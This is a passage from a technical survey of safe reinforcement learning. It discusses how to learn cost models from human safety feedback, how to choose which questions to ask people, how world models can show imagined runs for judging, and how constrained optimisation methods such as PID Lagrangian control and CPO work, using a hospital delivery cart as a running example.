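A cost model can predict every human judgement correctly and still allow a dangerous policy. Suppose nine of the cart's runs have a true cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 100. The average is 10, twice the budget of 5. Suppose also that the fitted model gives each good run a cost of −1 and the bad run a cost of 3. It labels all ten correctly and ranks the bad run last, but its average is −0.6, which is under the limit of 0. The model would show a violation only if it gave the bad run a cost above 9.

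Li and colleagues argue that this happens often because safety costs tend to be heavy-tailed: a few runs have far higher costs than the rest. One accident leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is still near others that it could hit. In their experiments, the Bradley-Terry model produced a roughly symmetric spread of costs, which underestimated the cost of the worst runs and therefore the average cost.

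Their method, PbCRL, changes the loss for runs that people label unsafe from −ln σ(Ĉ) to

−ln σ(Ĉ − δ), with δ > 0.

The interval from 0 to δ is a "dead zone", and the new loss pushes unsafe runs beyond it. With δ = 1, the upward push on an unsafe run whose cost is already 3 is about two and a half times as strong as under the original loss. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the new loss gives every unsafe run a higher cost than the original loss does. The proof covers only the safety loss and assumes that each run's cost can be adjusted separately. It does not show that the costs rise by the right amount.

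PbCRL sets the amount by adjusting δ during training to bring the share of recent runs that the model scores above 0 closer to the share that people label unsafe. This calibration detects when a model misses unsafe runs. It would not detect the error in the ten-run example, where the model already predicts the correct violation rate of 1 in 10 and is wrong only about the size of the bad run's cost. A limit on average cost requires information about size that safety labels do not contain. Low and Kumar's limit on the share of unsafe runs avoids this difficulty, though it allows the few unsafe runs to be very bad.

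Li and colleagues tested PbCRL mainly on simulated robots. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a series of targets, and in the Button task, it has to press the right button while some obstacles move. Each collision adds 1 to the cost, and a run lasts 1,000 steps.

| Source of the cost | Goal: reward | Goal: true cost (budget 20) | Button: reward | Button: true cost (budget 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
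| True cost known | 23.50 | 20.70 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| PbCRL | 23.41 | 18.50 | 8.73 | 37.51 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry model | 24.26 | 26.97 | 9.01 | 50.78 |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | −2.01 | 4.26 |

With the standard model, the agent went over budget by 35% on Goal and 27% on Button. Its learned cost on Goal was 0.12, close to the limit of 0, so the problem would not have been visible during training. RLSF was safe but nearly useless, which Li and colleagues attribute to it overestimating costs when people label long segments. The comparison puts RLSF at somewhat of a disadvantage, since Chirra and colleagues had used single-step labels for this kind of task.

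PbCRL's advantage was smaller on other tasks. On a walking task, the standard model stayed within budget and earned slightly more reward. On a box-pushing task, PbCRL met the budget but earned a third less reward than the agent that knew the true cost.

Li and colleagues ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the method at a time, and the results support using the dead zone. On Goal, the true cost was 28.05 with δ = 0, 27.46 with δ = 0.1, 18.50 with δ = 1 and 16.49 with δ = 2. The predicted distribution of costs was closest to the true one at δ = 1, but a hospital could not repeat that check because it requires the true costs. Without the labels gathered during training, the cost on Goal rose to 22.70, just over budget. Giving the standard model a stricter budget lowered its true cost but gave a worse balance of safety and reward, and in practice nobody would know how much stricter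 to make it.

The shape of the tail may not explain everything. On a simulated blocked road, the distributions predicted by PbCRL and the standard model were almost equally close to the truth, at distances of 5.9 and 6.0, but the standard model's policy still exceeded the limit.

The results also took a lot of labels. According to the paper's appendix, each method had 20,000 queries on the robot and driving tasks, 50 times the cart's 400. PbCRL used 18,000 of them before training and 2,000 during it. If each query meant watching two runs for a minute each, the staff would need 667 hours. The experiments also relied on two things a hospital would not have: a script that computed the answers from the true cost and, for the 18,000 early queries, runs by an agent that had trained with the true cost.

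Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that answers contain no noise or inconsistency. When they flipped 10% of the answers on Goal, the distance between the predicted and true cost distributions rose from 16.8 to 36.8. With 30% flipped, it was 82.8, slightly worse than the standard model's. They did not report the true cost of policies trained on those answers, so the effect on safety is unknown.

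### Learning from mixed feedback without a cost model

Errors in a cost model carry over into the policy, so some researchers skip the model. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* presents PreSa, an algorithm that learns a policy directly from a fixed set of recorded segments, without the agent acting in the world during training. People compare pairs of segments for task progress and label each segment as safe or unsafe.

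PreSa first trains a reference policy to imitate the recordings. It then trains a new policy, scoring each segment by how much more likely this policy is than the reference policy to take the same actions. The further a segment's score is above the average, the higher its estimated probability of being safe. Training fits the comparisons of task progress while requiring a high average probability for the correct safety labels, typically 0.9 or 0.95. In effect, the new policy learns to make safe segments more likely and unsafe ones less likely.

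On 38 simulated tasks, PreSa was safer on average than a method that first fitted separate reward and cost models, but it was not reliably safe. On the largest group of tasks, which had 21, its average cost was 1.23 times the budget. The paper's main text gives 0.78 for ten representative tasks from that group.

In the experiments, which included eight tasks with simple simulated robots, the average cost on those tasks was 2.01 times the budget with 100 pairs of segments, 1.09 with 500 pairs and 0.84 with 2,000. Each pair needs three answers (one comparison and two safety labels), so 400 answers would cover only 133 pairs. On this evidence, the cart would probably exceed its budget.

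These experiments included real human feedback, unlike the others in this section. On two simulated driving tasks, people judged 87% and 83% of PreSa's behaviour to be safe, compared with 70% and 55% for the method with separate models. When people gave a single overall preference that combined progress and safety, the resulting policy was safe 80% and 73% of the time. These results favour asking about safety separately, but the evaluation used only 10 runs per method across three training seeds, so the smaller differences could be chance. PreSa was also still unsafe in about 15% of runs, which is too many for driving.

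Without a cost model, the designers of the hospital cart would have no cost predictions to inspect and no model to transfer to a new cart, the way Chirra and colleagues transferred theirs.

### Mistakes and shared biases

Staff will sometimes give wrong answers, and the damage depends on whether the mistake is in a safety label or a comparison. The PreSa experiments flipped each kind of answer separately. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, flipping 30% of the safety labels raised the cost from 0.72 to 1.41 times the budget. Flipping 30% of the comparisons left the cost under budget but reduced the reward by two thirds. If the hospital can double-check only some answers, it should double-check the safety labels.

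Random mistakes average out over many answers, but biases may not. Shi and colleagues analyse an agent that performs K runs, each of which M people compare with a run by a reference policy. Each person's probability of preferring the agent's run may differ from an ideal judge's, by a total of at most ω over all K runs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that the agent's regret can be held to

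√(K/M) + ω,

and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

For 400 runs, the first term is 20 with one nurse and 10 with four, although four nurses would have to give 1,600 answers in total. If every nurse's probability is off by 0.05 on every run, the second term is 20 however many nurses there are. This could happen if the ward's staff had become used to porters squeezing past patients and no longer counted it as dangerous. Asking more staff from the same ward wouldn't help, but asking patients might.

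Shi and colleagues also show that pooling everyone's answers and treating them as unbiased can be much worse, with regret of up to ω√K. In the example, that is 400, the maximum possible regret over 400 runs. Their algorithm limits this regret by giving less weight to comparisons for which the fitted model's estimates are still uncertain. The work is purely theoretical and concerns preferences about overall performance, but cost comparisons have the same form, so the distinction between noise and bias should apply to them too.

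### Signs that a cost model is wrong

The most direct way to test the cost model is to have staff label recent runs. If they mark 10 of the last 50 as unsafe and the model predicted 3, the model is underestimating the danger, and the designers should refit it with the new labels and widen the dead zone. The test is weak when unsafe runs are rare, because a sample of 50 may well contain none.

Another warning sign is that measured harms, such as scuffs and contacts, increase while the learned cost stays within its limit. The model may be ranking runs correctly but underestimating the cost of the worst ones. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. On Button, the standard model predicted 82% of answers correctly and PbCRL predicted 80%, but only the standard model's policy exceeded the budget. The designers can raise the costs of the worst runs or limit the share of unsafe runs instead.

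When the cost model is overcautious, the agent earns little reward and causes very few incidents. For RLSF on Goal, the learned cost was 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2. Such errors can persist because the agent avoids places where the model overestimates the cost, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this made some of their policies too cautious. Staff should label shorter segments, including recordings of porters or simulated carts in the places that the cart avoids.

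If the model gives nearly every run the same cost, the agent gets little guidance on what to change. PbCRL adds a term to the loss that favours more varied costs. Halfway through training on Goal, the true cost was still 24.8 without this term, compared with 18.4 with it. The term's weight needs careful tuning, since raising it to ten times the chosen value cut the final reward from 23.4 to 6.5.

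Designers can also plot the predicted cost of each step beside a video of the run. Low and Kumar did something similar with known costs and found that their model attributed little blame to quiet stretches and most of it to the steps just after the run exceeded its budget. If the cart's predicted cost peaks in an empty corridor, credit assignment has failed, and staff should label shorter segments around the peak. Designers should also trust predictions less in new surroundings, since Chirra and colleagues found lower accuracy on runs that contained unfamiliar states.

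Finally, the hospital can show a few runs to several people and ask each person to judge them twice. If a nurse gives a different answer the second time, the question is probably close or unclear, and averaging more answers will help. If two nurses disagree and neither changes their answer, they are applying different standards, and the hospital has to decide which standard the cart should learn.

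## Choosing which questions to ask, and asking about danger without visiting it

Suppose 1 in 1,000 segments of the cart's runs shows something dangerous, and the hospital picks 400 segments at random for staff to label. The expected number of dangerous segments is 0.4, and the chance that there are none is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. So staff would probably label all 400 without giving the cost model any examples of danger. If the designers could find segments with a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous, the same 400 labels would yield about 40 examples.

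### Asking where models disagree

According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the most common uncertainty-based rule is to ask where an ensemble of models disagrees. The designers train several cost models on the same answers, each from a different random starting point, and compare their predictions for each candidate segment. Suppose three models put the chance that a segment is unsafe at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. At least two of them are badly wrong, and an answer will help correct them. If all three give 0.5, they agree that the segment is a close call, and one more answer would probably change little.

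The rule fails when all the models make the same mistake. If no labelled segment shows a drip stand, all three models may treat one as open floor and estimate a 0.01 chance of danger. Because their estimates agree, the system doesn't ask a person about it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that panels of automated judges have the same problem, since every judge can give the same wrong answer with confidence.

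Disagreement within an ensemble does give some information about its errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts which of two responses to a prompt people prefer. The ensemble made 9,155 errors on 37,614 new comparisons. The better of two uncertainty scores was higher for a random error than for a random correct prediction about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many errors therefore had uncertainty scores no higher than those of correct predictions.

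### Asking about what is new

RLSF, Chirra and colleagues' method for learning costs from labelled segments, selects runs by novelty to avoid the computation needed to train several networks. A state is novel if no labelled run contains a similar one. After each round of training, people label every run that contains at least e novel states, where the designer chooses e.

To decide which states are similar, RLSF converts each one into a short code,

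φ(s) = sign(As),

where s is the list of numbers describing the state and A is a matrix of random numbers. Each row of A defines a random dividing plane, and the sign records which side of it the state lies on. States that point in nearly the same direction usually get the same code. RLSF counts how often each code appears in labelled runs, and a count of zero means the state is novel. Adding rows to A makes the codes finer, so more states count as new.

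This rule also determines when to stop asking. As the policy stabilizes, its runs contain fewer new states and so prompt fewer questions. In a comparison by Chirra and colleagues, choosing runs by novelty worked best with about 1,950 queries, followed by choosing those with the most uncertain predictions and then choosing at random, with 2,000 queries each. However, the novelty rule doesn't limit the total number of questions. Across their tasks, people would have had to judge between about 650 and 7,900 runs, so the cart could use up its 400 answers while it was still discovering new corridors.

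Novelty is also a poor guide to danger. RLSF counts states and ignores actions, so a repainted corridor might prompt questions, but a dangerous action in a familiar corridor would not. Chirra and colleagues tried counting both states and actions and got worse results. The cart also has to complete a run before anyone can judge it, so feedback comes only after the cart has been exposed to any danger in the run.

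### Asking what would change the cart's behaviour

Ideally, the designers would choose the question whose answer is expected to improve the policy most. For a question q with possible answers y, the expected value of information is

VOI(q) = Σ P(y) V(y) − V₀,

where V₀ is the expected value of the best policy now and V(y) is the expected value of the best policy after answer y.

Suppose a shortcut through a waiting room would save the cart time worth 2 points of reward per run. The cost model gives a 30% chance that staff would call it unsafe, which the designers count as a loss of 10. If the designers don't ask, taking the shortcut has an expected value of 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1, so the cart stays out and gains 0. If they ask first, the cart has a 70% chance of gaining 2 and a 30% chance of gaining 0, so the question is worth 1.4 points. The safety of a storeroom that the cart never needs to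 enter could be just as uncertain, but asking about it would be worth nothing.

To calculate this exactly, the designers would have to refit the model and find a new best policy for every possible answer to every candidate question. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, consider that intractable for realistic tasks. Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model itself, is a substitute that takes less computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* describes it as the state of the art for small reward models, but it is hard to compute for large neural networks.

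The value of information also depends on the model's probabilities. If the model gives the waiting room a 0% chance of being unsafe, the cart takes the shortcut immediately and the calculated value of asking is zero. The hospital should therefore set aside some of its 400 answers for segments it chooses without the cost model. It could draw these at random from situations people already consider risky, such as doorways, lift lobbies and any pass within a metre of a patient.

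Active selection is not always worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) points out that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive when a language model starts out strong. This raises doubts about active selection when the candidates are already varied and relevant. Random choice is much less promising for the cart, since only 1 in 1,000 of its segments is dangerous.

### Acting only where the answers leave no doubt

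Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2023), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, also use disagreement to decide where the agent may act. Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate safety rules, each classifying every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. Between episodes, an oracle, such as a human expert, labels some of these pairs, and SABRE discards every candidate that conflicts with a label. The agent may take an action only if all the remaining candidates classify it as safe.

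Suppose the true rule is that the cart must not pass within some fixed distance of a person. Staff have called a pass at 0.4 metres unsafe and one at 1.2 metres safe. Any limit between those distances fits their answers, so the cart must stay at least 1.2 metres away. Staff can judge a pass at 0.8 metres without the cart attempting it, because SABRE can ask about any action available in a state the cart has reached. Their answer would halve the uncertain range, and seven such answers would narrow it to less than a centimetre.

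To find states where it needs answers, SABRE temporarily replaces the task reward with a reward for reaching states where the candidates disagree about some action. It trains a policy for this reward using only actions already known to be safe, runs the policy, and asks about the uncertain actions in the states it reached. After several rounds, it enlarges the set of permitted policies and repeats the process. It trains on the real task only at the end. A simpler agent could pursue the task throughout and ask whenever it was unsure, but it might rarely reach the states where answers would help most.

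The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The true safety rule is among the candidates, and every label is correct.
- The agent knows at least one policy that is always safe, such as standing still.
- A standard learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given.
- The environment and the candidate rules are simple enough for three measures of complexity, d_Π, d_θ and d_VC, to be finite.

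Under these assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training. With probability at least 1 − δ, its final policy also earns within ε of the best safe policy. The number of labels is, with similarly high probability, at most on the order of

A H² d_Π d_θ² d_VC log(1/ε) log(1/δ),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. The complexity measures describe how varied the states visited by safe policies are (d_Π), how much disagreement can remain among rules close to the true one (d_θ) and how flexible the set of candidate rules is (d_VC).

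The bound on episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, but the bound on labels grows only with log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the bound on episodes by at least 100 and the bound on labels by about 3. But the cart's 200 steps contribute a factor of 200² = 40,000 to the bound on labels, which is already 100 times the number of answers available. The cart may need far fewer labels in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee the hospital that 400 answers are enough.

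Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated task with four actions and five steps per episode. The true safety rule and all the candidates were linear. Over 7,000 episodes, 5,500 of them used to learn about safety, SABRE took no unsafe actions and asked about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard algorithm without safety constraints ended with a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. The simpler approach of asking when in doubt also performed very well, though it needed more rounds of labelling to learn the safety rule.

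Bennett and colleagues call the need for a correct set of candidates a major limitation. The hospital can't be sure that any list of rules includes what its nurses mean by crowding a patient. A single wrong answer could also permanently eliminate the true rule. Standing still isn't always safe for a cart, for example in front of a fire exit.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

SABRE can query people only about states the agent has reached. With a world model, people can also judge states the agent has never visited. Reddy and colleagues used this idea in ReQueST, which trains a world model on existing data, uses it to generate imagined runs, and has a person label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from these labels, and the agent then plans with both models.

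ReQueST generates four kinds of run. The first maximises disagreement among reward models, and the second maximises novelty. The third maximises predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that scores highly only by mistake. The fourth minimises predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger that a well-behaved agent would rarely produce. In each case the program searches for the run τ that maximises

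J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) is the quantity of interest, p(τ) is the run's probability under the world model, and λ sets how realistic the run must be. If λ is too low, people may not understand what they are seeing. If it is too high, the program produces only ordinary runs.

In one test, agents trained in one corner of a square and were then tested from the opposite corner, near a trap. Agents that received feedback only on their real training runs never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. ReQueST learned to identify every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. However, a program supplied the feedback. The test also favoured ReQueST because imagined runs could jump to any point in the square, whether or not the agent could get there. The data for the world model came from random exploration, which can itself be unsafe.

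Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, acknowledged that world models are hard to build for visually complex settings and proposed testing ReQueST in realistic 3D environments. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran such a test with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their simulated agent had to collect apples without falling off a platform or, in a second version, without touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours recording safe exploration for the world model. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging imagined clips by drawing curves to show how good each moment was.

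On the platform, training with ReQueST caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which led to over 900 falls even in the best case. All of ReQueST's falls during training were mistakes by contractors making the recordings. Its agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

The experiment also showed a drawback of choosing clips at random. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed the agent eating an apple. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with simple labels, the agent had so few examples of success that it barely managed to eat one apple consistently.

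### Driving inside the world model

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let a person create the imagined runs. They tested their method, DROPJ, on a racing game in which a car should cover as much road as possible without touching the grass. It has four steps:

1. A world model learns from recordings of past driving. The researchers made 600 of these, each 1,000 steps long, including some deliberately unsafe driving.
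2. A person drives inside the world model with the keyboard and visits dangerous places on purpose. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough.
3. The person compares pairs of 20-step clips from these drives and gives a reason for each preference. A reward model learns from the answers.
4. The car plans with both models. It imagines 15 possible sequences of actions, carries out the first four steps of the best one, and plans again.

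To collect the reasons, the program first asks the person whether each clip is safe. If only one is, that clip wins automatically. If both are safe, the person chooses the better one. The training target for the winner's probability is 1 when the reason is safety and 0.75 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 0.75 corresponds to a gap in predicted reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's score down. This makes the reward model prioritize safety, but it sets no limit on how often the car may drive unsafely.

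One person gave the main set of answers. The table shows how much of that person's time each method took to produce its best model.

| Method | Answers | Time answering | Other time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 3,675 step labels | 102 minutes | 242 minutes waiting for the computer |
| Driving, with step labels | 2,205 step labels | 61 minutes | 5 minutes driving |
| Driving, with comparisons | 500 comparisons | 62 minutes | 5 minutes driving |
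| DROPJ | 500 comparisons with reasons | 66 minutes | 5 minutes driving |

The figures leave out the time spent making recordings and the roughly ten hours of computing needed to train the world model. With step labels, driving gave only weak evidence of a higher reward than ReQueST and no difference in time on the grass, so its clearest benefit was saving time.

A conventional agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while training in the real game. The methods based on a world model added no real steps on the grass beyond the unsafe driving in the recordings. In ten test runs per method, DROPJ spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on comparisons without reasons. It slowed down for bends and earned less reward than the agent trained on comparisons that allowed ties.

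A second person then answered all of DROPJ's questions. The resulting car never touched the grass in testing and earned a reward of 2,086, compared with about 2,800 for the conventional agent. The two people disagreed on only 2% of pairs that included an unsafe clip, but on 23% of pairs in which both clips were safe. Wrong answers about unsafe clips did much more harm than wrong answers about safe pairs. Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60% of the answers about safe pairs with little effect on the time the car spent on the grass. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips, training tolerated up to 10% wrong answers to some extent but failed above 15%.

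A harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, needed 60 drives and 1,500 comparisons, and the car still had accidents. The designers could reduce one type of accident by giving its reason a higher target than the others, but this could make other types more common. Giving collisions with cars a lower target also made the car hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them.

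Each pair takes two or three answers, so the hospital's 400 answers would cover at most 200 pairs, while DROPJ needed about 300 pairs to minimise time on the grass. But if the limit is the nearly seven hours that staff can spare, rather than the number of answers, short clips may be a better use of their time than whole runs.

### Why world models are weakest where the danger is

The recordings that train a world model usually contain few accidents, so its predictions are least reliable where mistakes are most serious. An error can lead staff to judge an event that could never happen, and can later lead the cart to plan a path that ends in a collision. Rahtz and colleagues saw apples flicker in and out of view and long predictions turn into a jumble of colours. If the dangerous blocks were out of sight at the start of a run, the model's predictions showed them in made-up positions.

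Their experiments also provide the best evidence against this objection. They removed every recording that contained a violation, retrained the world model and collected new human feedback. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The agent seems not to have needed an accurate picture of falling, because contractors had explored near the edge and marked imagined clips there as bad.

This works only if warning signs come before the danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. The cart could learn to avoid stairs from recordings of porters walking past them, but a visitor who steps backwards out of a side room gives much less warning.

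For such cases, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest recording harmless versions of the accident, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier. The hospital could record the cart bumping into foam dummies at low speed. It would still have to check whether predictions learned from the dummies hold for people, who move and react.

A rough world model may also be good enough for simple tasks. When Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the recordings from 600 to 25, the model could barely reproduce bends, but DROPJ's car performed only slightly worse. With 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive. The harder game needed more recordings. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass had little effect, but changing both made the car drive much worse. A hospital that redecorated a ward might therefore need new recordings and answers.

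People can also skip imagined clips that look wrong. Both people skipped 172 of DROPJ's 600 questions, some because the world model made errors and others because the clips were ambiguous. Skipping prevents misleading answers, but if the model's errors are concentrated in dangerous scenes, people will skip the questions that matter most.

An agent that has learned from a world model still needs testing outside it. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to check their agent by running it in the learned simulator, but the simulator did not stay coherent for a whole run or match the real environment closely enough. They instead chose the reward model's settings based on how the agent performed in the original environment, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world task.

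## Training under a cost limit: constrained optimisation

Once the hospital has a reward, a cost and a budget, it needs a training algorithm that increases the reward while keeping the cost within the budget. Most algorithms do this by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and adjusting the weight during training.

### A price on cost

The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and it turns the constrained problem into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

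L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

An imagined opponent who picks λ to make L as small as possible shows why this works. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make L as low as they like by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J(π). The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the best policy within budget.

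For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. A fixed weight on cost is hard to choose in advance, but here the algorithm finds it by alternating between two updates:

1. Change the policy to increase expected total r − λc.
2. Measure the policy's cost and set λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)), where α is a step size.

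Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, the step size is 0.05, the measured cost is 40 and the budget is 25. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.05 × (40 − 25) = 1.25, so each unit of cost now takes 1.25 points off the reward instead of 0.5. If the next measured cost were 20, the multiplier would fall to 1.

Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach at a given λ. Kushwaha and colleagues show that the slope of g is d − J_c for the policy that reaches that value, so the second update moves λ downhill on g, towards the opponent's best choice. In practice, λ changes again before the policy has fully adapted to the last change.

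### Why the cost overshoots

The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it responds late. As a toy model, suppose the right multiplier is 1 and each round of training changes the cost by 10 × (1 − λ). Starting from the example above, the cost and multiplier change as follows. The last column shows a correction explained below.

| Round | Cost | Multiplier after the update | Cost with a proportional term |
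|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 1.25 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 1.88 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 2.06 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 1.72 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 1.02 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 0.30 | 23.8 |
| 6 | 17.7 | 0 | 25.6 |
| 7 | 27.7 | 0.14 | 26.3 |
| 8 | 36.4 | 0.71 | 25.9 |
| 9 | 39.3 | 1.42 | 25.3 |

The multiplier rises as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost approaches 25. It then pushes the cost far below the budget, where the agent gives up reward unnecessarily. By the time the multiplier has come down, the cost is climbing again, and by round 9 it is almost back to its starting value.

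In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons and also found that the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Control engineers would recognise this as badly tuned integral control, in which a controller reacts only to the accumulated error.

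A larger step size makes the multiplier react faster. In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, this shrank the oscillations and eventually removed them, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the limiting case. Because L is linear in λ, the exact best response to a fixed policy is zero if the policy is under budget and the largest allowed value if it is over. The paper replaces the linear objective with one that avoids these jumps, and its method met the budget for mean cost in all six test settings.

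### Steadier control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues borrowed the usual engineering remedy, a controller with proportional, integral and derivative terms (PID):

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running total of excesses, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, counted as zero if the cost fell. The three constants K set the strength of each term. When K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary update.

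The proportional term keeps the Lagrange multiplier high while the cost is over budget and lowers it as soon as the cost falls. In the toy model, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.05 keeps the cost between 20 and 26.3 from round 2 onwards. The derivative term acts before the cost reaches the budget, because it raises the multiplier whenever the cost is climbing. On the button task, it removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to react. The integral term is still necessary, because without it the multiplier would fall to zero once the cost reached the budget.

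On the four tasks that Stooke and colleagues examined most closely, the proportional term reduced total violations during training over a wide range of step sizes. Making every reward 10 times as large also makes the right multiplier 10 times as large. To avoid having to retune it, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. Learning was then nearly identical for reward scales from 0.1 to 10.

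The integral term can still cause trouble at the start. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that it grows very fast when the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe. Fifty rounds at a cost of 40 against a budget of 25 add 750 to the total, and removing them would take another fifty rounds at a cost of 10. The paper replaces the total with a weighted average in which old excesses gradually count for less. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller, which estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID rules are special cases of this controller. The paper tests it only in simulation.

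Another approach leaves the multiplier slow and adds a second, immediate penalty. An augmented Lagrangian method penalises the square of the excess, so a large violation affects the very next policy update. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, adjust the size of this penalty to how sensitive the cost is. Their effective price on cost is

λ + α max(0, J_c − d) / ‖∇J_c‖²,

where α now sets the strength of the correction and ‖∇J_c‖ measures how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. Where a small change in the parameters would change the cost a lot, the correction is gentle, and where the cost barely responds, it is strong. The extra term is zero for any policy within budget, so it does not alter which policies solve the original problem.

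A single multiplier for the whole task also gives safety the same weight in a crowded doorway as in an empty corridor. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. This makes oscillation worse, partly because the network can generalise a high multiplier from a hazard to safe states nearby. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to reduce the oscillation.

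### Limiting each step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, does not keep a running multiplier. It tries to make every single update respect the budget. Let x be the change in the policy's parameters. CPO looks for the x that will

maximise gᵀx subject to (J_c − d) + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost. The first constraint requires the new policy's cost, as predicted by a linear approximation, to be within budget. This approximation is reliable only for policies close to the current one, so the second constraint keeps the new policy within a trust region. H measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's choice of actions, and δ limits the size of that alteration.

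With a single cost, this small problem has an exact solution, including a multiplier that CPO recalculates at each update. CPO then checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shortens the step if it fails the check. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no step within the trust region could bring it within the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost and ignores reward.

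Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one update can overshoot. Even when the prediction says the new policy is within budget, its true cost can be as high as

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the old policy. With common settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the guarantee permits an excess of 140 over a budget of 25. The theoretical version of the algorithm has no such excess, but its steps would be too small to be useful.

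CPO did much better in the original experiments than its guarantee. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every task. An ordinary multiplier method usually managed this by the end of training but not throughout. In one task, it seemed to have the cost under control until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. A fixed penalty worked worst. On the same task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

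Later methods vary the same idea. Projection-based CPO (PCPO) takes the best step for reward and then moves to the nearest policy predicted to be within the cost limit. C-TRPO reshapes the trust region so that it contains only policies predicted to be safe. Like CPO, both need the matrix H, and working with H takes a lot of computation for a large neural network.

### Switching between reward and cost

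*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) removes the multiplier. Before each update, the algorithm estimates every cost. If no cost exceeds its budget by more than a small tolerance η, it takes an ordinary step to increase reward. Otherwise, it picks one cost that does and takes an ordinary step to reduce it.

When the cost crosses the budget in either direction, CRPO switches objective at the next update, whereas a multiplier that has grown large keeps suppressing reward after the cost is back within budget. CRPO has no multiplier to initialise or multiplier step size to tune, and it can start from an unsafe policy. Any standard algorithm can carry out its updates.

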